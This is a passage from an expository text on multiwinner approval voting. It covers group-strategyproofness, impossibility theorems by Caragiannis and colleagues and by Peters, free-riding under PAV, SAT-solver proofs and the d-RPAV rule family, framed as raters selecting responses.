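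Neither rule is strongly group-strategyproof. In the example, rater 6 can add e to her ballot, which changes the committee from {a, d} to {d, e}. She still approves one response on the committee, but rater 7 now approves two instead of one. A dictator who approves fewer or more than k responses is indifferent between several committees, and she can choose among them to benefit another rater.

Protecting against trades can leave many raters without any response they approve. If rater 7 goes first, {d, e} wins, and the five raters who approve a get nothing.

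### Drawing the order by lot

Drawing the order at random gives every rater the same chance of going first. But after the draw, one rater still decides most of the outcome. A first rater who approves exactly k responses fills every place, and six of the seven raters in the example approve exactly two. The probabilities are:

| Committee | Who must go first | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, b | 1, 2 or 3 | 3/7 |
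| a, c | 4 or 5 | 2/7 |
| d, e | 7, or 6 followed by 7 | 1/6 |
| a, d | 6, followed by anyone except 7 | 5/42 |

The committee {a, d}, the only one that gives every rater something she approves, is the least likely.

No coalition can make all its members better off if raters vote after learning the order, but if they vote before the order is drawn, a coalition may be able to raise every member's average number of approved winners, as it can under a random dictatorship. Suppose two responses will win and four raters approve {x, a}, {x, b}, {y, c} and {y, d}. With honest ballots, the first rater's pair always wins. Rater 1 gets two approved responses if she goes first, one if rater 2 goes first and none otherwise, for an average of 3/4. The others have the same average. If all four report {x, y}, each is certain to get one approved response.

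Here too, the deal is not self-enforcing, since rater 1 could raise her average to 5/4 by returning to her honest ballot.

### Treating raters alike without a lottery

A rule is *anonymous* if its outcome depends only on the ballots, not on who cast them, and *unanimous* if it selects a committee whenever all raters approve exactly its members. AV is anonymous, and with one place or m − 1 places it is also weakly group-strategyproof. For the sizes in between, researchers do not seem to have published either a general rule that is anonymous, unanimous and weakly group-strategyproof or a proof that none exists. Caragiannis and colleagues list a full description of the weakly group-strategyproof rules as an open problem.

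For two places and four responses, such a rule does exist. It ignores raters who approve everything or nothing, and works as follows:

1. If {a, b} is among the best committees for any rater, select {a, b}.
2. Otherwise, if {c, d} is among the best committees for any rater, select {c, d}.
3. Otherwise, every remaining ballot is {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} or {b, d}. If two of the ballots have no response in common, or no ballots remain, select {a, b}. If not, select the first of these four pairs that appears on a ballot.

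If honest ballots select {a, b} in step 1, the raters for whom it is best will not join a coalition, and their ballots ensure that step 1 still selects it. If honest ballots select {c, d} in step 2, the raters for whom it is best also stay honest, so a coalition can only change the outcome to {a, b}. No rater prefers {a, b} to {c, d} in this case, because any rater who did would have {a, b} among her best committees, and step 1 would have selected it.

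In step 3, a rater can gain only if her own pair wins, so all members of a successful coalition must approve the same pair. If {a, b} won because two ballots had nothing in common, then either both of those ballots remain, or the one that remains has nothing in common with the coalition's pair. If another pair won because it came first, the raters who approve it keep it ahead of the coalition's pair.

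The rule treats all raters alike but favours some responses. If one rater approves only a and the other 99 approve {c, d}, it selects {a, b}. The rule is also not Pareto-efficient. If the 99 approve {a, c} instead, it still selects {a, b}, although {a, c} would be better for them and no worse for the remaining rater.

In *Group strategy-proof rules in multidimensional binary domains*, Aradhye and Peters (2024) study rules that can select any number of responses. They assume that each rater wants the selected set to have the smallest possible Hamming distance from their ballot. For three responses, they give a weakly group-strategyproof rule that treats all raters alike and all responses alike. If at least half the raters approve no more than one response, the rule selects only the response that everyone approves, or nothing if there is no such response. Otherwise, it selects every response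 that at least one rater approves. Aradhye and Peters conjecture that similar rules exist for more responses.

They also prove that with at least four raters and three responses, no unanimous rule that treats raters alike and responses alike is strongly group-strategyproof. A dictatorship is strongly group-strategyproof if any set can win, because the dictator always gets exactly the set she approves, and misreporting to help another rater would give her a worse one. This argument fails when the committee size is fixed.

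### The impossibility theorem

In 2024, Caragiannis and colleagues proved the following:

> If k is at most m − 2 and there are at least 3(m − k) raters, no unanimous rule is strongly group-strategyproof.

The theorem holds even if the rule treats raters or responses unequally, and regardless of how much computation the rule uses. The proof constructs an election with rankings inside one with approval ballots, then applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

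First, a unanimous and strongly group-strategyproof rule must be Pareto-efficient. Suppose it selects K although another committee, K′, is better for one rater and at least as good for everyone else. If all raters report exactly K′, the rule must select K′ by unanimity. One rater gains and nobody loses, which contradicts strong group-strategyproofness.

Next, suppose some people, called *rankers*, each submit a strict ranking of the same m − k + 1 responses, from which one must win. The proof replaces each ranker with a group of m − k raters. The first rater approves the ranker's favourite, the second approves her top two, the third her top three, and so on. The proof also adds k − 1 dummy responses, which every rater approves.

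The paper illustrates this with two rankers, three responses x, y and z, and a committee of two, so there is one dummy, d₁.

| Ranker | Ranking | Her first rater approves | Her second rater approves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x, y, z | x, d₁ | x, y, d₁ |
| 2 | y, z, x | y, d₁ | y, z, d₁ |

A Pareto-efficient rule must select all the dummies. If it left one out, the committee would contain at least two ordinary responses, and a ranker's first rater would approve at most one of them. Replacing one she doesn't approve with the missing dummy would help her and hurt nobody. The committee therefore always consists of the k − 1 dummies and one ordinary response. Treating that response as the winner gives a rule for the rankers.

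Every ordinary response can win under this ranking rule. If all rankers put x first, then all raters approve x and the dummies, and any committee other than x and the dummies would be worse for some raters and better for none.

The ranking rule is also strategyproof. Suppose ranker 1, who ranks x, y, z, could change the winner from z to y by submitting a false ranking. In the approval election, her two raters could produce the same change by casting the ballots that correspond to the false ranking. The second rater would gain because she approves y but not z, and the first would lose nothing because she approves neither. They would therefore be a successful coalition, which strong group-strategyproofness rules out.

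The same argument works for longer rankings. If a ranker lies and gets a winner she ranks higher, the raters in her group whose ballots include the new winner but not the old one gain, and the others are indifferent. The proof relies on the strong standard here because the indifferent raters may also have to change their ballots.

Since k is at most m − 2, the rankers have at least three responses to choose from. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem therefore implies that one ranker is a dictator. This is not yet a contradiction, because it describes the outcome only for ballots that come from rankings.

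The contradiction comes from a ballot that does not fit this pattern. The example has three rankers, and ranker 1 is assumed to be the dictator. The table shows three lists of ballots for three ordinary responses, leaving out the dummies, which everyone approves. Rater (1,2) is ranker 1's second rater, and so on.

| Rater | First list | Second list | Third list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1) | x | y | x, y |
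| (1,2) | x, y | x, y | x, y |
| (2,1) | x | x | x |
| (2,2) | x, y | x, y | x, y |
| (3,1) | y | y | y |
| (3,2) | x, y | x, y | x, y |
| Winner | x | y | ? |

The lists differ only in the ballot of rater (1,1). The first two come from rankings. In the first, x wins because ranker 1 ranks it top, and in the second, y wins because she ranks it top instead. In the third, rater (1,1) approves both x and y, which no ranker's first rater would do.

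Suppose the third list shows the raters' true approvals. If x does not win, rater (1,1) can drop y from her ballot, which produces the first list and makes x win. Rater (2,1) gains, and rater (1,1) is at least as well off. If x wins, rater (1,1) can drop x instead, which makes y win. Rater (3,1) gains, and rater (1,1) is again at least as well off. A coalition can therefore manipulate the outcome whatever the rule selects, so no such rule exists.

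This happens under AV. In the first list, x beats y by five approvals to four, and in the second, y beats x by the same margin. In the third, they tie at five each. Whichever way the tie-break goes, rater (1,1) can reverse the result as a favour.

### How far does the theorem reach?

The condition on the number of raters comes from the final step, which replaces each of three rankings with m − k raters. The blue-sky example has six responses and two places, so the theorem as stated would require 12 raters, but the example has only seven.

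But six raters are always enough. We can let the rankers rank only x, y and z, add the k − 1 dummies, and have nobody approve the remaining responses. A Pareto-efficient rule will not select an unapproved response, since replacing it with some ranker's favourite would help a rater and hurt nobody. Each ranker then needs only two raters. Any additional raters can approve nothing.

With two raters, any rule that is both strategyproof and Pareto-efficient is also strongly group-strategyproof, because the pair cannot help one member without hurting the other. The serial rule and AV with a fixed tie-breaking order are examples. Caragiannis and colleagues leave open the cases of three, four and five raters.

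They also call the case k = m − 1 "mysteriously open". For three or more responses, we can settle it by looking at the one response that does not win. For example, selecting two of three responses means choosing one to leave out, and a rater who approves x and y wants to leave out z.

In general, we can swap approved with unapproved responses on every ballot, and selected with unselected responses in every outcome. Each rater still disagrees with the outcome on the same responses, so her preferences do not change. A unanimous, strongly group-strategyproof rule for selecting m − 1 responses could therefore be turned into one for selecting a single response, which the theorem rules out when m is at least 3. So with six or more raters, no such rule exists for any committee size from 1 to m − 1.

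### Limits on the number of approvals

The theorem assumes that raters may approve any number of responses. Caragiannis and colleagues ask whether it still holds if nobody may approve more than k. The question comes from participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which projects a city should fund. If all projects cost the same and the budget covers k of them, a city might let each resident approve at most k projects.

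The same swap shows that capping approvals at k does not help when k is at least 2. The proof for m − k places uses only ballots with at least m − k approvals. Swapping approved and unapproved responses turns these into ballots with at most k approvals, for a committee of k. The impossibility therefore holds even if every rater truly approves at most k responses.

The cap does help when only one response is selected. Suppose each rater approves at most one response, and the rule selects the alphabetically first response that anyone approves. This rule is unanimous, treats all raters alike, and is strongly group-strategyproof. A rater who approves the winner would lose from any change, so she will not join a coalition, and her ballot prevents later responses from winning. A coalition could make an earlier response win, but nobody approves any of those, so no member would gain. The drawback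 is that a single rater can make response a win even if all the others want response b.

Assuming that every rater approves exactly k responses also avoids the problem. A dictator then has a unique favourite committee and always gets it, so she cannot choose between equally good committees to help another rater, and the dictatorship is strongly group-strategyproof. The raters must truly approve exactly k responses, though, and a rule that every ballot list k responses cannot ensure this. For example, a language model in *HybridQuestion* that found 150 candidates acceptable would be indifferent between many sets of 100, and as a dictator it could choose among them to help another model.

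### Rules that ignore a unanimous vote

The theorem applies only to unanimous rules. A rule that always selects the same committee is not unanimous, and it is strongly group-strategyproof because no ballot can change the outcome.

A slightly more responsive rule chooses between two fixed committees, such as {a, b} and {c, d}. It selects {a, b} if at least one rater prefers it, and otherwise selects {c, d}. When {a, b} wins, the raters who prefer it will not help anyone replace it, and when {c, d} wins, no rater prefers {a, b}. But the rule can never select {a, c}, even if every rater approves exactly those two responses.

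When there are only two responses and one place, a rule of this kind can also be unanimous. It selects a if anyone prefers a, and b if at least one rater prefers b and nobody prefers a, so a single rater can prevent b from winning, however many others prefer it. Manjunath (2012), in *Group strategy-proofness and voting between two alternatives*, calls these "consensus" rules and proves that with more than two raters, only they and constant rules are strongly group-strategyproof.

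### Protecting the least satisfied rater

The theorem also resolved a question about *minimax approval voting*, a rule designed to protect the least satisfied rater. It selects the committee whose largest Hamming distance from any ballot is smallest. In the blue-sky example, AV's committee {a, b} differs from rater 7's ballot on four responses, while the minimax committee {a, d} differs from each ballot on at most two.

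An example from LeGrand and colleagues shows that minimax approval voting is not strategyproof. Six raters choose two of five responses, and their approvals are {c, d}, {d, e}, {c, d, e}, {e}, {a, c, d, e} and {b, c, d, e}. With honest ballots, {c, e} and {d, e} tie, and each includes one response the first rater approves. If she falsely adds a and b to her ballot, both pairs appear to suit her much less, and the rule selects {c, d}, the two responses she actually approves.

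Researchers therefore looked for rules that are harder to manipulate and still come close to the minimax result. A rule has an *approximation ratio* of r if the largest distance from its chosen committee to any ballot is never more than r times the smallest possible. LeGrand and colleagues showed that a k-completion rule has a ratio of at most 3. Suppose the best possible committee is within distance t of every ballot. The dictator's committee is at least as close to her ballot as the best committee is, so it is also within t of her ballot. We can get from the dictator's committee to any other rater's ballot in three steps, first to the dictator's ballot, then to the best committee, then to the other ballot. Each step is at most t, so the total distance is at most 3t.

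In 2010, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that every Pareto-efficient rule has a ratio of at most

3 − 2/(k + 1),

which is 7/3 for two places. If t is at least k + 1, this holds because two committees can differ on at most 2k responses, so the ratio is at most 1 + 2k/(k + 1). If t is smaller and the rule does not select the best committee, Pareto-efficiency guarantees that some rater prefers the rule's choice. That choice is closer to her ballot by at least 2, so a route through her ballot has a total length of at most 3t − 2.

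AV with a fixed tie-breaking order and the serial rule both achieve this ratio. Both are strategyproof, and the serial rule is also weakly group-strategyproof. No strategyproof rule can have a ratio below 2 − 2/(k + 1), so it is unclear how much lower the ratio can go.

The 2010 paper narrowed the ratio for strongly group-strategyproof rules to two possibilities, exactly 3 − 2/(k + 1) or infinity. To see why it cannot be lower, suppose seven raters each approve a different one of seven responses, and two responses win (k = 2). A rater whose response loses can falsely approve all five losing responses. The old committee is now at distance 7 from her ballot, while a committee of two of the five would be within 3 of every ballot. A rule with a ratio below 7/3 would therefore have to select at least one of the former losers. The rater who approves that response gains, and the rater who lied is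 no worse off because her own response had already lost.

Caragiannis and colleagues reported "several unsuccessful attempts in both directions" to determine which of the two ratios was possible. The 2024 theorem showed that only the infinite one is possible. A strongly group-strategyproof rule cannot be unanimous, so when all raters approve exactly the same k responses, it must sometimes select a committee other than those k. The best committee then has distance 0 from every ballot and the rule's committee has a positive distance, so the ratio between them is infinite.

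A rule with an infinite ratio may still come close to the best result. Any two committees differ on at most 2k responses, so even a rule that always selects the same committee is never more than 2k further from a ballot than the best possible result. The theorem by Caragiannis and colleagues rules out only guarantees expressed as a ratio, and they note that a strongly group-strategyproof rule might still stay within a small fixed distance of the best result.

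### Classifiers trained on strategic labels

The theorem has a similar consequence for machine learning when the people who supply the training labels care about the result. Suppose several agents label m data points as positive or negative, and a classifier must label exactly k of them positive, as when a school has k places or a bank can grant k loans. Each agent wants the classifier to disagree with her labels on as few points as possible. Caragiannis and colleagues observe that this is the same problem as choosing a committee. The points are the responses, the positive labels are the approvals, and the number of disagreements is the Hamming distance.

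The standard method, empirical risk minimisation, chooses the classifier with the smallest weighted total of disagreements with the agents' labels. When all agents have equal weight and the classifier must label exactly k points positive, this is the same as AV. A single agent therefore cannot gain by mislabelling points if ties follow a fixed order, but a coalition can.

For classification more generally, Reshef Meir and his co-authors studied a lottery that draws one agent, with probability proportional to her weight, and chooses the classifier that best fits her labels. No single agent can gain by lying. With n agents, the total number of disagreements is on average at most 3 − 2/n times the minimum, and no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a better ratio.

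Lotteries no longer achieve any finite ratio if we require strong group-strategyproofness. Caragiannis and colleagues consider a lottery over rules that are each strongly group-strategyproof. By the theorem, each of these rules must sometimes choose the wrong classifier even when all agents submit the same labels, with exactly k positive. Empirical risk minimisation makes no errors on those labels, while the lottery makes some on average.

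This result does not cover lotteries that protect against coalitions only on average. Drawing the order of raters at random does not give even that protection, because the four raters who agreed to report {x, y} all raised their averages.

The result also depends on agents being able to submit labels that no available classifier matches. If every agent labels exactly k points positive, some classifier always matches each agent's labels completely. The agent whose labels decide the outcome then gets exactly what she wants, so Meir's lottery is safe against coalitions even in the strong sense.

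## Can a rule represent minorities among the raters and still reward honesty?

Under approval voting, a lone rater never gains by lying, but a large minority can get none of the responses it approves. Suppose nine raters choose three responses. Five approve a, b and c, and the other four approve only d. Approval voting selects {a, b, c}, since each has five approvals and d has four. Peters uses this example to argue that a group with more than a third of the votes should get at least one of three places.

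PAV selects {a, b, d} instead. Once a and b are in the committee, c would add 5 × 1/3 to the score, or about 1.7, while d would add 4. But PAV is not strategyproof, so the question is whether any rule can protect minorities as PAV does without giving raters a reason to lie.

### What a minority can claim

If n raters share k places equally, n/k raters have a claim to one place. Voting theorists turn this idea into a condition called *justified representation*:

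If at least n/k raters all approve the same response, at least one of them must approve a response in the committee.

In the example, n/k is 3. The four raters who approve only d exceed this number, so the committee must include d.

PAV always satisfies justified representation. Suppose PAV chose a committee W of k responses, and a group of at least n/k raters all approve response c but approve no member of W. For each member of W, work out how much the score would fall if we removed it. A rater who approves r members of W, with r at least 1, contributes 1/r to each of those members' falls, or 1 in total. The raters in the group contribute nothing. The k falls therefore add up to at most n − n/k, so at least one is smaller than n/k. Replacing that member with c would lose less than n/k and gain at least n/k from the group alone, so W did not have the highest score.

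Justified representation is a weak requirement, because it guarantees a group of 60% of the raters only one response, even if there are ten places and its members agree on everything. PAV also satisfies a stronger version. If a group is ℓ times the minimum size that justified representation covers, and its members agree on ℓ responses, then at least one of them must approve at least ℓ of the chosen responses.

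Peters's impossibility theorem uses a condition we can call *minimal proportionality*, which is even weaker than justified representation. It applies only when every two ballots are either identical or have no response in common, as when raters vote for separate parties. In that case, if at least n/k raters approve only response c, then c must win a place. The example with nine raters shows that AV violates even this condition.

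### Free-riding on other raters' approvals

In Peters's example with five raters and three places, three raters approve {a, b, c}, two approve {a, b, d}, and the last rater gains by marking only d. The PAV scores show how:

| Committee | Everyone is honest | Last rater marks only d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c | 8.50 | 7.00 |
| a, b, d | 8.17 | 7.33 |
| a, c, d | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| b, c, d | 7.50 | 7.00 |

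All five raters approve a and b, so these two responses are safe, and c and d compete for the third place. Once a and b are in the committee, c or d is an honest rater's third approved response, so her approval adds only 1/3 to its total. The three supporters of c therefore add 1, and the two supporters of d add 2/3. If the last rater, who supports d, hides her approval of a and b, PAV counts d as her first approved response, and her approval adds 1 instead of 1/3. The total for d rises to 4/3, so d overtakes c.

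This is *free-riding*, in which the rater lets others secure the popular responses and saves her influence for a response that needs it. Peters notes that the same trick works against other proportional rules, including Edvard Phragmén's.

Under PAV, a rater can also gain by adding responses she doesn't approve. Peters originally denied this in the paper but withdrew the claim in November 2024. For example, let ten raters choose two responses. Two raters approve {a, c}, two approve {a, d}, two approve {b, c} and two approve {b, d}. The ninth approves only a, and the tenth approves only c. The committees {a, b}, {a, c} and {c, d} tie with a score of 9, and {a, b} wins alphabetically. If the tenth rater falsely adds d to her ballot, {c, d} rises to 9.5 and wins, so she gets c.

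### Peters's theorem

Peters proved in 2018 that free-riding is not a peculiarity of PAV. In its corrected form, the theorem is:

> If k is at least 3, m is at least k + 1 and n is a multiple of k, no rule is weakly efficient, minimally proportional and safe from free-riding.

A rule is *weakly efficient* if it never selects a response without an approval when at least k responses have one. A rule is *safe from free-riding* if no rater can gain, in the superset sense, by leaving responses she approves off her ballot.

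The theorem is strong because these requirements are weak. Every strategyproof rule is safe from free-riding, so no strategyproof rule can be both weakly efficient and minimally proportional for these numbers. The same is true of coalition-proof and group-strategyproof rules, since they are all strategyproof. The theorem by Caragiannis and colleagues relies on raters who lie to help others, while this one needs only a single rater acting in her own interest.

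### Three raters, four responses

The proof starts with the smallest case, in which three raters choose three of four responses, so each committee leaves out one response. Since n/k is 1, a single rater is a large enough group to claim a place.

We first need a slightly stronger version of minimal proportionality. If one rater marks only d and nobody else marks d, then d must win, even if the other two ballots overlap. To prove this, suppose first that the other two raters both mark {a, b, c}. Minimal proportionality then makes d win. The two raters then change to their actual ballots, one at a time. If a change made d lose, the committee would become {a, b, c}. A rater who truly approved all three would then have gained by dropping responses, which the rule does not allow.

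Suppose next that the raters approve {a, b}, {c} and {d}. Responses c and d must win, and the rule has to choose between a and b for the last place. We can assume it chooses a, since otherwise we could swap their names. The table shows what follows.

| List | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a, b | c | d | a, c, d |
| 2 | b | a, c | d | b, c, d |
| 3 | b | a | c, d | a, b, d |
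| 4 | b | a, d | c | a, b, c |
| 5 | b | d | a, c | b, c, d |
| 6 | b | c, d | a | a, b, d |
| 7 | b | c | a, d | a, b, c |
| 8 | a, b | c | d | b, c, d |

In the first step from list 1 to list 2, rater 2 adds a to her ballot, so the ballots become {a, b}, {a, c} and {d}. Suppose she truly approves both a and c. If they did not both win, she could drop a from her ballot, which would restore list 1, where both win. The committee must therefore be {a, c, d}.

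Rater 1 approves a and b but gets only a. If she drops a, we reach list 2, where b and d must win. If the third winner were a, she would have gained by dropping it. So the third winner is c.

The other rows follow the same way. In each list, one rater marks two responses and gets one of them. Another rater adds that response to her ballot, and then the first rater drops it. After seven such steps, list 8 has the same ballots as list 1 but a different committee. A rule cannot return two committees for the same ballots, so no such rule exists.

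### Searching for the proof by computer

Peters found this proof with the help of a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true-or-false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. With three raters and four responses, there are 4,096 possible lists of ballots, including blank and full ones. A rule assigns one of four committees to each list, so there are 4⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible rules, too many to check one by one.

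The method uses one variable for each pair of a ballot list and a committee. The variable is true if the rule selects that committee for that list. Some conditions ensure that the rule selects exactly one committee for each list, and others exclude committees that violate minimal proportionality. The remaining conditions forbid any pair of outcomes that would let a rater gain by dropping responses. An assignment that met all the conditions would fully describe a suitable rule, but the solver showed that no such assignment exists.

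Such an answer gives little insight by itself, so Peters used another program to extract a *minimal unsatisfiable set*, a collection of contradictory conditions that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. This set showed which few ballot lists matter, and Peters then simplified the argument by hand.

Three constructions extend the result to larger elections. Each turns a suitable rule for a larger election into one for a smaller election:

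- To reduce the number of responses, add a response that nobody approves and apply the larger rule. Weak efficiency keeps the extra response out of the committee.
- To reduce the number of raters from qk to k when there are k + 1 responses, copy each ballot q times and apply the larger rule.
- To reduce the committee size by one, add a response and a rater who approves only that response. It always wins, and the remaining members form the smaller committee.

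The 2018 version did not assume weak efficiency, which left a gap in the first construction. Boas Kluiving, Adriaan de Vries and Pepijn Vrijbergen noticed the gap, and Peters added the assumption in 2020.

The copying construction depends on the fact that raters who approve exactly the same responses cannot gain by manipulating a strategyproof rule together. If they change their ballots one at a time, no change can increase the number of selected responses that the rater making it approves. Because they all approve the same responses, the whole series of changes cannot increase that number for any of them. Under a strategyproof rule, a coalition can therefore gain only if its members' approvals differ, as those of the four vote traders under AV did.

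### Smaller committees and other numbers of raters

With one place, n/k equals n, so minimal proportionality concerns only unanimous votes. AV satisfies it and is strategyproof.

With two places and an odd number of raters, AV even satisfies justified representation. In this case, any group with a claim to a place contains more than half the raters. The response with the most approvals has at least as many supporters as the group has members, so its supporters are also a majority. Two majorities always share a rater, so someone in the group approves that response.

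Filling two places is harder when the number of raters is even. If two raters approve {a, b} and two approve {c, d}, each pair of raters has a claim to a place, but all four responses tie under AV, and alphabetical tie-breaking selects {a, b}. Peters found that with at least four responses, no weakly efficient rule can both represent such groups and prevent all lies that bring a superset gain. If raters may lie only by dropping responses they approve, and minimal proportionality is the only requirement for representation, the SAT solver finds suitable rules for small elections.

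It also finds suitable rules in some cases where k is at least 3 but n is not a multiple of k. With three places, a response needs only one supporter to claim a place if there are three raters, but two if there are four, so the condition is weaker with four raters. The rules are given as long tables, and Peters knows of no short description of them. He thinks the impossibility may well return when n and m are large.

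More computing power may not be enough to answer this question. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) reports that SAT solvers scale poorly as the number of voters grows, and uses mixed-integer linear programming instead for a related problem about committees.

The impossibility does hold for every n of at least k² if slightly smaller groups can claim a place. Peters proves this for rules under which a response must win whenever more than n/(k + 1) raters approve it and nothing else, whatever the other raters approve. With ten raters and three places, a group then needs three raters instead of four.

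A restriction on preferences may also help. Suppose the responses have a natural order, such as from shortest to longest, and each rater approves everything within some range. Peters's tests on small elections suggest that his impossibility result does not hold for such ballots, but he leaves finding a good rule for them as an open problem.

### Other routes to the same conflict

Duddy (2014), in *Electing a representative committee by approval ballot*, proved an earlier impossibility theorem that uses a different idea of representation. It shows that any rule satisfying both a representativeness condition and a Pareto condition is manipulable. Peters describes the representativeness condition for three responses and two places. If one group of raters approves x and a group with one more member approves y and z, then for at least one size of the groups, the larger group must not take both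 places. The Pareto condition forbids selecting x without y if everyone who approves x also approves y and at least one other rater approves y.

Duddy's theorem also covers rules that choose committees by lottery. It holds for smaller committees than Peters's theorem does because it assumes a stronger representation condition. With 11 raters and two places, justified representation doesn't guarantee a place to a group of five, but Duddy's condition requires that some such group get one.

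Peters cites a result by Martin Lackner and Piotr Skowron suggesting that AV is the only strategyproof rule that is also *consistent*. Consistency means that if two separate groups of raters would each elect the same committee, they also elect it when they vote together. PAV is consistent too, but not strategyproof. So even in the cases that Peters's theorem leaves open, a rule that is both proportional and strategyproof would probably not be consistent.

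All of Peters's rules return exactly one committee. In 2020, Kluiving, de Vries and colleagues asked in *Analysing Irresolute Multiwinner Voting Rules with Approval Ballots via SAT Solving* whether a rule could do better by returning several tied committees. They assume that raters are cautious, meaning that a rater lies only if every committee that might then win is at least as good for her as every committee that might win if she is honest, and strictly better in at least one of these comparisons. They prove that, for the same values of n, m and k as in Peters's theorem, no rule is minimally proportional and Pareto-efficient and also gives cautious raters no reason to lie.

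Their proof for three raters and four responses needs only three lists of ballots:

| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Possible committees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c, d | a, c, d | b, c, d | {a, c, d} or {b, c, d} |
| c, d | a | b, c, d | {a, c, d} |
| c, d | a, c, d | b | {b, c, d} |

Pareto-efficiency requires c and d to win in every list. In the second list, a must also win because only rater 2 marks it and rater 2 marks nothing else. For the same reason, b must win in the third. Suppose the first list is honest. If {b, c, d} is among the winning committees, rater 2 can mark only a and get {a, c, d} for certain. If {a, c, d} is among them, rater 3 can mark only b. So neither committee can be among the winners, but a rule has to return at least one.

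Allowing ties helps if we assume only weak efficiency. Kluiving and colleagues describe a rule for three raters, four responses and three places. It finds the largest group of raters who together approve no more responses than the group has members, and every committee that contains all those responses ties for the win. If the ballots are {a, b}, {c} and {d}, the group is raters 2 and 3, so {a, c, d} ties with {b, c, d}. Peters's proof starts by assuming that the rule chooses one of these two committees, so its first step fails for a rule that reports a tie. But the product team still has to choose one of the tied committees, and any fixed way of choosing brings the problem back.

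A rule might also represent minorities and reward honesty if the same option can fill several places. Suppose raters approve kinds of response, such as stories or experiments, and the rule decides how many places each kind gets. Voting theorists call this party-approval voting. If there are as many places as raters, each rater can fill one place with a kind she approves. This is strategyproof and gives every group its share. It doesn't work for individual responses, because two raters may choose the same one and leave a place unfilled.

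With more raters than places, however, representation and strategyproofness conflict again. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues, 2022) shows this for rules that treat all raters alike. If k is at least 3, there are at least k + 1 parties and n is a multiple of 2k, no such rule can both be strategyproof and give a place to every party that at least n/k raters approve exclusively. With fewer parties than places, a rule could give each party a place regardless of the ballots. But if a group's representation must grow with its size, the impossibility already holds with four parties. With two places, a variant of AV meets the conditions.

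The computer proof for six raters, four parties and three places is much longer than Peters's. The smallest contradictory set the researchers found contains over 20,000 conditions and refers to 635 lists of ballots. They checked the whole theorem with Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step, and did not try to turn the computer proof into a readable one.

Delemazure and colleagues also propose a weaker standard, which requires only that raters who get nothing they approve cannot gain by lying. The Chamberlin–Courant rule meets this standard and satisfies justified representation. It selects the committee that gives as many raters as possible at least one response they approve. If the winning committee W contains nothing a rater approves, her honest ballot adds no points to W and one point to every committee that contains something she approves. No other ballot can give those committees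 more points or W fewer.

Raters who do get something can still free-ride. Suppose three raters choose two responses and approve {a, b}, {a} and {c}. The Chamberlin–Courant rule selects {a, c}, which satisfies all three. If the first rater marks only b, every pair of responses satisfies two raters, and {a, b} wins the alphabetical tie-break, giving her both responses she approves. A group's size also stops mattering under this rule once each member approves one of the chosen responses, so a group with 60% of the raters may get only one place out of five.

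### How many ballots must a free-rider know?

Free-riding is risky because a rater who leaves a popular response off her ballot may cause it to lose. In the example with five raters, the last rater needs to know that a and b will win without her vote.

In *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, Sinay and Gonen (2026) measure how much a rater needs to know about the other ballots to manipulate the vote. They assume that she knows some of those ballots and nothing about the rest. She drops a response from her ballot only if doing so is *safe*, meaning that she never loses a response she approves of and would otherwise get, whatever the unknown ballots contain. Dropping it must also get her an additional response she approves of in at least one case.

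When n raters choose k responses under PAV, knowing n/k ballots, rounded up, can be enough for a rater to gain by misreporting her approvals. Suppose 100 raters choose five responses, and a rater who approves a and b knows of 20 ballots that mark only a. PAV must then select a, whatever the other 79 raters do. If she leaves a off her ballot, it is still selected, and her support for b counts 1 instead of 1/2. This can only help b, and in a close race it gets b into the committee.

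If she knows at most ⌊n/(k + 1)⌋ − 1 ballots, no drop is safe. With 100 raters and five places, this limit is 15 ballots. Suppose 15 raters mark only a, and she again considers dropping a and marking only b. She cannot rule out that the other 84 raters all approve b, c, d and e, and that 76 of them also approve f.

In that case, b, c, d and e win, and a competes with f for the remaining place. The 15 known ballots add 15 for a. The 76 supporters of f already have four approved responses, so they add 76 × 1/5 = 15.2 for f. If she is honest, her ballot adds 1/2 for a, which wins by 15.5 to 15.2. If she drops a, f wins and she loses a response she approves of.

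For 100 raters and five places, the two general bounds don't settle whether knowing 16 to 19 ballots can be enough for safe free-riding. An example with six raters and two places shows that the lower bound cannot be raised in general. Both bounds fall as the committee grows, so with ten places, knowing ten suitable ballots out of 100 is enough.

Sinay and Gonen also propose a family of rules between PAV and AV, which they call d-RPAV. A rater's j-th approved response in the committee adds

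d / (j + d − 1)

to the score. With d = 1, this is PAV. As d grows, later responses count almost as much as the first, and the rule approaches AV. Free-riding becomes less attractive because a rater's support for a response depends less on what else she marks.

The price is weaker representation. Under d-RPAV, a group needs dn/k members instead of n/k before justified representation protects it. No drop is safe for a rater who knows at most dn/(k + 2d − 1) ballots, rounded down, minus one. For 100 raters and five places:

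| d | Score for a rater's first to fifth approved response | Group size that guarantees representation | Known ballots at which no drop is safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (PAV) | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25, 0.20 | 20 | up to 15 |
| 2 | 1, 0.67, 0.50, 0.40, 0.33 | 40 | up to 24 |
| 3 | 1, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.43 | 60 | up to 29 |
| 5 | 1, 0.83, 0.71, 0.63, 0.56 | 100 | up to 34 |

Setting d to 3 almost doubles the number of ballots the rule is secure against, but a group must be three times as large to have a guaranteed claim. At d = 5, the guarantee covers only a response that all the raters approve.

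A group below the threshold may still win a place. In the example with nine raters and three places, the four raters who approve only d are far below the nine that the guarantee requires when the parameter is 3. Response d wins a place anyway because it adds 4, while a third response for the majority would add 5 × 0.6 = 3.

As the parameter grows, the number of ballots approaches half the electorate. Sinay and Gonen conjecture that no reasonable rule except AV can do better. They don't know whether another rule could offer more security for the same amount of representation. Other proportional rules may be much less secure than PAV. Sinay and Gonen cite concurrent work by Ai and Tao on the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each rater an equal budget to spend on responses she approves. Under Ai and Tao's slightly different assumptions, knowing a single ballot makes safe manipulation possible.

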